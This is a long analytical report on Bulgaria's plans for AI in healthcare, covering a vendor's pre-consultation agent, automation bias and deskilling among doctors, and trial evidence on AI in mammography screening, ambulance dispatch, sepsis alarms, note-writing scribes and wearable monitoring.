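Sirma, a Bulgarian software company, wants patients to talk to an AI agent before they see a doctor. Dejan Nenov, its senior vice president for healthcare, makes the case in Sirma's *Healthcare Delivery Must Begin Before the Doctor Walks In*, an undated text based on an interview for the publication Kapital Zdrave. The company has an obvious commercial interest, as Nenov recommends its own products, Sirma.AI and Medrec:M Clinic, as an immediate way to improve care.

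The agent would interview the patient about symptoms, family history, medicines, allergies, past operations and risk factors. It would structure the answers, flag important symptoms and write a summary that the doctor could check, edit or reject. Nenov also wants such agents to judge how urgent a case is and organise the next steps.

Nenov's best argument is that doctors spend part of each visit finding a laboratory result or working out which tablets the patient takes, and that an agent could do much of this beforehand. The gain would probably be largest in general practice, where Bulgaria is short of doctors. He would begin with narrow, frequent tasks like these, and he is scornful of earlier digital projects that merely gave doctors another screen to fill in. He also argues that the software has to suit the local language, regulations and clinical habits. He is right, though this argument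 favours a Bulgarian supplier.

Nenov's argument about money is weaker. He describes Bulgarian healthcare costs as out of control, but adds that the country spends only about half the EU average per person. Spending has grown quickly from a low level, which is a different problem from costs being out of control.

Sirma would keep doctors accountable for clinical decisions and let them trace everything the software produced to the original documents. More complex tasks would get more human oversight. Nenov would allow the software more autonomy in low-risk, repetitive work, in which he includes patient interviews and routing.

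Having an AI agent decide how urgent a case is can be very risky, whereas having it record an allergy may be low-risk if the doctor asks about it again. Suppose a woman having a heart attack describes only nausea and tiredness, and the agent books her an appointment for later in the week. No doctor would review that decision in time. When the agent writes a summary, a doctor can delete a false sentence but cannot easily notice that a symptom is missing. The doctor could repeat the whole interview to check, but then the agent would save no time.

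Nenov wants to measure results, including administrative time, documentation quality, clinicians' satisfaction and the number of unnecessary visits. His list omits the number of serious illnesses the agent misses. That number matters most for a tool meant to reduce visits, because a visit that looks unnecessary beforehand sometimes turns out to be essential.

The ministry also wants AI to help take patient histories, but with a person clearly in the lead. Sirma would go further by having AI speak to the patient first, though it too would leave the final clinical decision to a person.

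### Doctors and patients

Several Bulgarian doctors have told journalists that they welcome AI as a tool for doctors. On World Heart Day, 29 September 2026, the health news site Zdrave.net quoted a Professor Dimitrov, who described AI as an analytical tool that can support decisions at every stage of care, rather than a separate stage. The cardiologist Ivo Petrov told BTA, in an undated interview, that AI should serve people only under the strict control of medical teams. At a surgical symposium in Ruse, Dr Ivelin Yotsov was sceptical about fully robotic operations, according to BNT News' *Surgeons from five continents discuss in Ruse the balance between artificial intelligence*.

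The oncologist Lyubov Simeonova is more worried about patients who use AI alone. She said on the Bulgarian television channel bTV that almost every patient checks symptoms online before an appointment (Zdrave.net, 14 September 2026). She described young women with slightly heavier periods who become convinced that they have lung cancer and go straight to an oncologist without a scan. Others may be so frightened by what they read that they avoid doctors altogether. She thinks the real danger begins when patients decide to treat themselves.

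"Almost every patient" is one doctor's impression, and an oncologist is more likely than most doctors to meet people who fear cancer. Still, if patients already consult a general chatbot at home, as she reports, a clinic could reasonably offer them a tool like Sirma's agent, which passes their answers to a doctor. That would be safer than self-treatment, provided the agent did not discourage anyone from coming in.

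The Bulgarian Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, declared in August 2026 that this was no time for experiments at the expense of Bulgarian healthcare. It was responding to a series of bills on control, spending and corruption in the health system, so the statement doesn't show whether it supports or opposes clinical AI. The association asked for an expert debate with the institutions, the parties in parliament and everyone else affected, Duma (11 August 2026) reported.

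The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, published *Deployment of artificial intelligence in healthcare* in 2024, more than a year before the vision. In it, CPME asks developers to design AI around the actual demands of healthcare. This is a useful test for the ministry's long list of uses, some of which seem to start from what the technology can do.

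Four doctors who speak to journalists don't represent their profession, and they may well be keener on technology than most of their colleagues. Their statements describe patients only from the doctors' point of view. A survey could correct this if it asked about specific situations, such as whether a patient would let a program decide how soon she sees a doctor. General questions about liking or trusting AI would be much less useful, because people could have very different uses in mind. WHO/Europe encourages governments to consult patients and the public more widely, and warns that people may reject systems developed without them, however good the technology is. UNRIC reports that 81% of EU countries already involve outside groups in shaping the rules.

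### Where the views really part

Vigenin, Nenov, the doctors and the ministry all want a human to keep control, but opinions differ on how much that control can achieve. Vigenin treats the doctor's judgement and responsibility as the main safeguard. Nenov thinks the doctor's check will work if the software makes its output easy to trace and override. Kluge is more doubtful, because he thinks health workers trained to trust a system they cannot question will make mistakes outside their control. If he is right, an override button is not enough, and hospitals need to train staff before they install the software.

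Kluge says the technology works and Nenov promises that it will save time, but neither cites a trial. WHO/Europe nevertheless urges countries to make sure that AI systems have been tested for safety, fairness and real-world effectiveness. The ministry asks for clear evidence of benefit before wide use, which is stricter than anything Nenov proposes.

They also disagree about whether Bulgaria must put its health data in order first. Nenov says the digital building blocks already exist. That claim is more plausible for an agent that collects new information from each patient than for a program that must learn from years of old records. Vigenin sees more obstacles. He told the forum that the European Health Data Space should help research on cancer and rare diseases, but that the need to agree on common standards is slowing it down. He also wants clear guarantees for personal data. Adib and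 colleagues want strong rules on consent and independent oversight of data, with a clear distinction between public-interest and commercial research.

The sharpest difference is over liability. Vigenin and Nenov leave responsibility with the doctor, which benefits a company that sells the software. WHO wants the law to divide responsibility among everyone involved, including developers and hospitals. In its policy brief of November 2026, WHO warns that patients may struggle to prove who was at fault and what caused the harm when AI contributed to a decision, according to the abstract in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026). A doctor's promise to take responsibility would do little for patients who cannot prove fault.

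Only Vigenin directly names a source of funding, the national budget. Nenov wants Bulgaria to spend differently rather than just more, but does not say whether the insurer, the clinic or the patient would pay for the agent. Who pays could determine whether a small municipal hospital gets any software at all.

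## Whether a doctor's final decision is enough protection

The vision's main safeguard is that AI assists while a health professional makes the final decision and takes responsibility for it. The Bulgarian Ministry of Health adds that staff must remain able to judge the software critically. The safeguard works only if their judgement catches the software's errors. The main reason to doubt that it will is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and have since found it in medicine.

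### Copilot and autopilot

The ministry considers human oversight possible both when an AI agent works as a "copilot", helping a person with a task, and when it works on autopilot. But it doesn't say that an agent on autopilot must have human oversight.

With a copilot, oversight is fairly clear. The program drafts a discharge summary, the doctor corrects it, and nothing leaves the ward until she signs. If someone reads and signs every document a program produces on autopilot, it is a copilot again. If not, the hospital can only check a sample. If it checks one summary in twenty, an error in any particular summary has a 95% chance of getting through. Sampling can show that a program makes too many mistakes, but it does little to protect a patient whose summary lists the wrong dose of a blood thinner.

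The ministry's example of autopilot is paperwork, but mistakes in paperwork can harm patients because a GP may prescribe from a discharge summary. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, also expects agents to make errors that build up over several steps and are hard to trace. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but it is plausible. If an agent copies a wrong allergy into the first document, the next three will repeat it, and a doctor who compares them will find no discrepancy.

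It would be safer to choose the mode based on the consequences of an unnoticed error, which the ministry does not do. An appointment reminder could then run on autopilot, while a person would check anything that a clinician will act on.

### How the doctor's check can fail

If a radiologist opens a head scan that a program has already marked as normal, she sees the program's answer before forming her own. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that Xu, a Columbia University researcher, found that people, including doctors, deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first.

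She may also search less carefully, because the AI has marked nothing for her to check. Sánchez describes a 2026 experiment in which Taib and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers as they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the effect in ordinary screening may be much smaller. Still, a cancer that the AI misses is probably the hardest error for a doctor to catch when making the final decision, because there is no suggestion to disagree with.

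The radiologist is also short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, and then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%, and in 29, correct advice led them to fix a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The balance between harmful and helpful changes depends on how often the AI was wrong, so it is weak evidence about a real product.

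The doctor can't see why the program classified the scan as normal, so she has no reasoning to check. After several years, she may also have read so few scans without the program that her independent opinion, which the ministry relies on, has become less reliable.

However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so a doctor who knows she will be held personally responsible for an error may check more carefully. This is probably the best argument for the ministry's rule, but experiments on written cases can't test it well, because a wrong answer doesn't harm a patient or end a career.

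### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes one of the most direct tests, which took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got the original suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

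Doctors with the original suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If that gap came entirely from the three cases with flawed suggestions, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

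All the doctors in the trial had trained, so it can't show whether training helped, only that training didn't fully protect them. The trial also had no group without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* partly fills that gap with a simulation in which wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals below its starting level. The AI in the trial made errors in half of all cases, far more than any hospital would tolerate. Errors that frequent might have made the doctors suspicious, and a program that is nearly always right could mislead them more easily when it does fail.

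Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that their program, CORA, made by itself. They asked 46 doctors from 21 countries 16 skin-disease questions each. The doctors first answered alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported it, and could change their own answers.

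Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, so on average CORA clearly helped. The results were worrying when the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. In these cases, doctors kept their own answer 23 out of 25 times when they thought that none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but only 8 out of 23 times when they thought that at least one did.

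Those last numbers are small, and the researchers observed the doctors' opinion of the sources rather than varying it at random. The doctors also had a second chance at every question, which might have raised their scores a little even without CORA. Still, a wrong answer with a plausible reference seems much more dangerous than one without a reference.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A hospital therefore can't prevent this just by having a senior colleague give the first opinion instead of an AI.

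### The doctor, the program, or both

The ministry assumes that a doctor with AI is safer than AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases with the usual reference material, and some also had GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

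Later results for doctors working with AI are better. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors did not outperform CORA either.

Adding an expert doesn't help because doctors reject some good advice and accept some bad advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who were wrong adopted CORA's correct answer 64.3% of the time, and doctors who were right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when CORA's was wrong. Suppose doctors working alone make 200 errors in 1,000 cases, and their errors are unrelated to the program's. At those two rates, the totals would be as follows.

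| Errors in 1,000 cases | Doctor alone | Program alone | Doctor decides after seeing the program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program wrong in 5% of cases | 200 | 50 | 92 |
| Program wrong in 30% of cases | 200 | 300 | 195 |

Doctors prevent 26 of the good program's errors but add 68 by rejecting correct advice, while with the bad program they prevent far more errors than they add. The example is crude, since difficult cases are difficult for everyone and doctors would probably learn to distrust a program that is wrong 30% of the time. But it suggests that the ministry's rule protects patients mainly against software that is poor or has got worse without anyone noticing, and less against the rare errors of a very good program.

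This doesn't mean Bulgaria should let programs decide alone. In a written case, someone has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. A doctor may notice that a patient is confused or hiding how much he drinks, but a test on written cases doesn't measure this. The models in these experiments are also well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026. Better models make fewer errors, but people may also check them less.

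There is also direct evidence in favour of oversight. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model, with general cardiologists. The cardiologists reported clinically significant invented statements in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. When they oversaw the model, they caught most such statements, and the combination produced fewer errors overall. The 6.5% excludes any inventions the cardiologists missed. Many of the inventions they reported were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex.

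A copilot that speaks during an appointment may be harder to oversee, because the doctor is still deciding what to ask. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based copilot of this kind and found a sign of overreliance.

### What happened to colonoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence for the deskilling that the ministry fears comes from colonoscopies at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

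*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, on days when the software was off. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

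The researchers suggest that doctors become less motivated and less focused when they get used to AI support. Another quite plausible explanation is that the doctors hurried. Poland suspended a screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers couldn't rule out hurrying because they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking and no comparison clinics without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

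*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The Norwegian team counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

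| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI on | Later, with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of vigilance may be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the software, since it didn't improve their results. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, three of them 25 or fewer, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

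A hospital that buys such software will probably keep using it. If a system fails, Bulgaria would therefore face something closer to the Polish situation, in which doctors who are used to AI have to work without it for a day. But the Polish result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Neither study included complete beginners.

### Do explanations help?

The extra tools that the ministry wants for explaining opaque systems are meant to let staff check, audit, correct or switch them off.

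*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* gives the main argument for explanations, which is that doctors can use them to verify the reasoning behind a diagnosis. But explanations for wrong answers often aren't visibly bad. CORA's sources, a kind of explanation, helped doctors reject wrong answers only when the sources looked irrelevant. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that, in a study of rare blood diseases, biased AI answers removed much of the AI's benefit for less experienced doctors, and showing them the model's reasoning did not restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

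Many tools also have a technical problem, because they produce the explanation after the program has given its answer. A tool may colour the part of an X-ray that seems to have influenced the result, but this only approximates what the program did. Sánchez notes that small changes in the image can alter such an explanation, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer.

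Explanations may still help an engineer investigate a series of errors, and patients have good reasons to want them. But the ministry shouldn't count on them to help a busy doctor catch a mistake. It would probably do better to ask how quickly she can check the AI's answer. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a written diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. Sánchez suggests this difference could explain why AI has helped more with finding things on images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea.

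### Possible remedies and the ministry's teaching plans

The simplest remedy is for the doctor to record her own opinion before she sees the AI's. Xu's finding supports this, and it takes only extra time. But it doesn't fully solve the problem, because all the doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first, and some still gave up correct answers. It also can't work for software that sorts scans by urgency, since the software has to sort them before a doctor looks. The vision doesn't specify whether the doctor or the AI should assess a case first.

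The ministry's main remedy is training. Its planned modules on how models work and where they fail sound much like the course the Pakistani doctors had already taken, so they are unlikely to be enough. Practice may work better than lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then worked on a diagnosis with a chatbot. The ministry also plans case discussions for students, which would give them some practice.

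A doctor can satisfy a rule about human control by signing without looking, and the ministry's planned audits could reveal whether this happens. Sánchez proposes studying how often doctors overrule the software, but warns that a rate near zero could mean either blind trust or an excellent program. A hospital could tell these apart by recording the doctor's first answer, the program's answer, the final decision and, later, the true diagnosis, but the vision doesn't call for such records.

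Regular work without AI is the most obvious protection against deskilling. Sánchez suggests testing unaided performance at intervals, but nobody knows how often this would be needed. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The ministry's planned fallbacks and exercises would prepare a hospital for a breakdown, but they wouldn't keep up a radiologist's skills unless she regularly read scans without AI, which the ministry doesn't require.

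### What evidence would settle the matter

The most useful study would be a randomised trial in ordinary hospitals with real patients. Some doctors would work alone, some would see the AI's answer first, and some would record their own answer before seeing it. The researchers would also record what the AI would have decided alone, then count how many of its errors the doctors caught and how much of its correct advice they rejected.

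Such a trial would have to be large. If a program is wrong in 2% of cases, researchers need 10,000 cases to observe 200 errors. They could use fewer by mixing in old scans with a known diagnosis and a deliberately wrong AI answer, provided that no real patient's care depended on them. Chanda and colleagues also want experiments that separately vary whether the answer is correct and how good its sources are, which would show whether a convincing reference causes doctors to defer to the AI.

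Measuring deskilling requires a longer study that compares clinics that introduce AI with similar clinics that don't, and records how many patients each doctor sees and how long each examination takes. The study should include trainees and continue for years, because three months is too short to distinguish a loss of skill from the effects of a busy winter.

If doctors in such trials caught most of the program's errors and rejected little of its good advice, the ministry's rule would be adequate. If they caught few errors, a hospital could have a second doctor, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, read the cases where the first doctor and the program disagreed. This would still miss cases where the two agreed on a wrong answer. The ministry's pilots could supply some of this evidence if hospitals recorded doctors' first answers from the start, since nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

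## What trials show for the uses the document names

Hospitals have run trials with real patients, not just written cases, of some of the systems the Bulgarian Ministry of Health wants. These trials are the best test of the ministry's claim that experience abroad clearly shows a return on investment in all clinical and administrative processes.

Five uses from the vision make a reasonable sample: reading medical images, ranking emergency calls, warning of sepsis, drafting medical notes, and providing digital therapy where there are no specialists. What the researchers measured matters a lot, because an accurate program may not change what staff do, and saving a doctor ten minutes a day doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. A return on investment is even harder to show, because it requires comparing the gain with the cost.

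### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence for any of the five uses comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* on 31 January 2026, about two weeks before the vision appeared. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays).

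In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the standard method. In the other, AI first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10 and one read the rest, with the software's help in finding suspicious areas. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, and the other figures come from Gommers and colleagues.

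| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it is still uncertain whether AI reduces interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, and the result fell just within that limit. One radiologist with AI can therefore replace two for most mammograms without a large rise in missed cancers.

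Screening with AI was more sensitive and found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been caught at a later screening or never have harmed the woman. Earlier treatment may benefit women whose tumours would have grown, but it is unnecessary for those whose tumours were harmless.

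The expert panel believes the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer large interval cancers with AI (38) than without it (48). These results are encouraging, but they don't include deaths from breast cancer.

The clearest gain was a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading work. Much of that came from dropping the second reader, so a hospital where one radiologist already reads each image would save far less. MASAI also provides little evidence about the ministry's other imaging uses, because finding a tumour on a screening mammogram is a very different task from finding a haemorrhage on a head scan at night.

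### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

Dispatch software has much less evidence behind it. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies from 2021 onwards. Only two were randomised trials, and these showed no consistent improvement.

The newer trial, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), took place in two Swedish regions. It covered 1,245 moments when an ambulance became free while at least two adults with low-priority complaints were waiting. In about half of these moments, chosen at random, the dispatcher saw which patient the program rated most at risk. The researchers counted the dispatcher's choice as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient whose vital signs later turned out to be worst, or if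 the patients tied.

Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with the program and 62.5% without it. Picking at random would have given 55.7%. The difference between the results with and without the program is only just statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues admit that a different set of random numbers for filling in missing data could make it non-significant. They also stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis.

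Dispatchers followed the program's advice about 81% of the time. The researchers estimate that following it every time would have raised the share of correct choices to 72.2%, so dispatchers made worse choices on average when they overruled it. But they were judging patients by telephone, which is hard.

The trial measured whether the sickest patient got the ambulance, not whether that patient recovered better. It also tested an easier task than the one in the vision, because the Swedish dispatchers left out all the most urgent calls and those where location affected the decision. A program that helps choose between two patients who can both wait may not be safe for choosing between a patient with a stroke and one with a heart attack.

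An older trial from Copenhagen shows that an accurate program can fail to help. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to possible cardiac arrests. Across all the calls it processed, the software recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers recognised 77.5%. In the randomised comparison, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also no faster to recognise an arrest with the alert.

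### Sepsis alarms

Sepsis treatment works better when it starts early, so doctors have good reason to want an early warning. A program can provide the warning, but someone still has to examine the patient and give antibiotics.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial from 2022 with 598 sepsis patients at one American emergency department. Patients treated with the AI program got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the control group, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. But the system also notified a pharmacist automatically, and the pharmacist may have made as much difference as the AI.

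*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports on TREWS, a sepsis alarm from Johns Hopkins University. Deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alarm within three hours than when they did not. The comparison was not randomised, and staff probably answer alarms faster on quiet wards, where patients may get better care anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared TREWS, according to HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026), but clearance doesn't remove this limitation.

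The most encouraging large trial tested CONCERN, a broader alarm that estimates every hour whether a patient on an ordinary ward is getting worse. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays in the United States. Patients whose care team saw the score had a 35.6% lower risk of death than patients with usual care, and their stays were 11.2% shorter. CONCERN works from nurses' behaviour, such as how often and at what times they check on a patient. Its lead researcher, Sarah Rossetti, says in Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that it would not work without the nurses' decisions and records. That is a serious problem for Bulgaria, which has about half as many nurses per person as the OECD average, because CONCERN cannot detect a nurse's worry about a patient if the nurse has no time for an extra check.

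Other trials don't confirm such a large effect. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled randomised trials of several kinds of hospital alarm. They estimated that the odds of death with alarms that use predictive models were 1.22 times those with standard care (95% range 0.61 to 2.31). This range is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm, and they rate their confidence in the estimate as very low. They used only 13,716 observations across all types of alarm, so the estimate can't include the whole CONCERN trial.

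Less rigorous evidence is more favourable. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies in emergency departments that linked sepsis alerts to a 19% lower risk of death. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a study in Korean secondary hospitals, which may resemble Bulgaria's district hospitals more than an American university clinic does. Patients there got stronger antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner after an alarm, but the difference could be due to chance.

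Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends as much on who receives the alarm and how they respond as on the program's accuracy. In a 2020 study they reviewed, nurses working remotely checked the risk scores at 19 American hospitals. The researchers estimated that this avoided 3 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients, though the study was not randomised. A similar arrangement might suit Bulgaria, because one team could serve several municipal hospitals that are too small to have somebody watching the scores all night.

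### Drafting medical notes

Researchers have mostly tested one kind of note-writing software, the "AI scribe", which listens to an appointment and drafts the note for the doctor to correct.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of two AI scribes with 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties. Over two months, doctors with a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than doctors without one. Doctors with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits. They reported somewhat less exhaustion and said the notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors.

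A larger study, with more than 1,800 AI scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians at five American institutions, found a similar saving of 16 minutes of documentation time a day, or 10%. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, clinicians who used the scribe in more than half their visits saved about three times as much, but only 32% of users did so. The study was not randomised, so these frequent users may have differed from the others in other ways. The time clinicians spent on records outside working hours did not clearly change.

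In a Wisconsin trial in which clinicians started using an AI scribe at different times, documentation fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, and clinicians felt less exhausted, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. That saving is useful, particularly for a busy GP, but it is well short of the savings found in simulations. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a 69.1% reduction in documentation time in simulated primary care appointments, about seven times the saving at the five American institutions. This gap is relevant to ministry officials assessing suppliers' demonstrations.

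The evidence overall is not very solid. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pools the studies of documentation time and finds a small average saving, but the range of uncertainty includes no saving. None of the main studies here shows that patients became healthier, which is acceptable as long as the tools are presented as administrative rather than clinical.

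### Therapy where there is no therapist

The ministry names no product or target condition for digital cognitive behavioural therapy, so it is impossible to say which trials would be relevant.

Digital therapy doesn't have to involve AI. A course can give every patient the same lessons and exercises on a screen, or it can be a chatbot that writes a new answer each time. Good results from a fixed course would be weak evidence that a chatbot is safe, because a chatbot can invent advice. It would also be hard to apply results from people with mild depression to people who are thinking of suicide.

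Researchers often compare digital therapy courses with a waiting list, which may make almost any attention look effective. For a Bulgarian village, it would be more useful to compare them with the care people there get now, perhaps a GP and some tablets, and with a video call to a psychologist in Sofia. A trial should measure symptoms and ability to work several months later, and count how many people gave up the course and how many got worse without anyone noticing. It should also compare patients who had a person checking on them with those who did not, because digital therapy won't fix the shortage it is meant to address if it works only with such support.

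### How often a wearable's alarm would be right

The vision opens with prevention, stating that AI, together with wearable sensors and other technology, makes it possible to monitor hundreds of bodily measurements continuously and detect changes long before a person becomes clinically ill. But even a very good test can produce mostly false alarms when few of the people tested are ill.

Suppose 100,000 people wear a device that screens for a disease, and 500 of them have it. The figures here are illustrative. The device has 90% sensitivity, so it detects 450 of the 500. It has 95% specificity, so it raises a false alarm for 5% of the 99,500 healthy people, which is 4,975. About 8% of the 5,425 alarms are correct. The second column shows the same device in a group of 10,000 people at high risk, again with 500 ill.

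| | General population | High-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| People who wear the device | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| People who are ill | 500 | 500 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 450 |
| False alarms | 4,975 | 475 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 49% |
| Ill people who get no alarm | 50 | 50 |

If a GP needs 20 minutes for each person with an alarm, the false alarms in the general population would take about 1,660 hours, or most of a working year for one doctor. Some of the healthy people with false alarms would also go on to have scans and see specialists. Bulgaria is short of GPs, so other patients, including people who are already ill, would wait longer. The 50 ill people whose watches gave no alarm might put off seeing a doctor because they think they are healthy.

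A device that checks every day could raise more false alarms. If its errors were independent from day to day, 51% of healthy wearers would get at least one false alarm within two weeks. In practice, errors are not independent, because the same people tend to trigger them repeatedly. A manufacturer can also reduce false alarms by requiring several abnormal readings before the device alerts the wearer, but this delays the warning for people who are ill.

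The Copenhagen trial shows that this happens in practice. Of the 169,049 emergency calls that the software processed, 0.7% concerned a cardiac arrest. Its specificity was 97.4%, better than in the example, but only 17.8% of its alarms were correct. That may be acceptable for a cardiac arrest, since the person could die within minutes and sending an ambulance is a quick way to find out. It is harder to justify for a possible sign of arthritis, which the ministry also hopes to predict from wearable devices, because arthritis is much less urgent.

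The ministry should start with high-risk groups and with diseases for which early treatment clearly helps. Before it recommends any device, it should also decide who will examine people after the device raises an alarm.

### Whether any of this saves money

None of these studies is a full comparison of costs and benefits, but several contain part of one.

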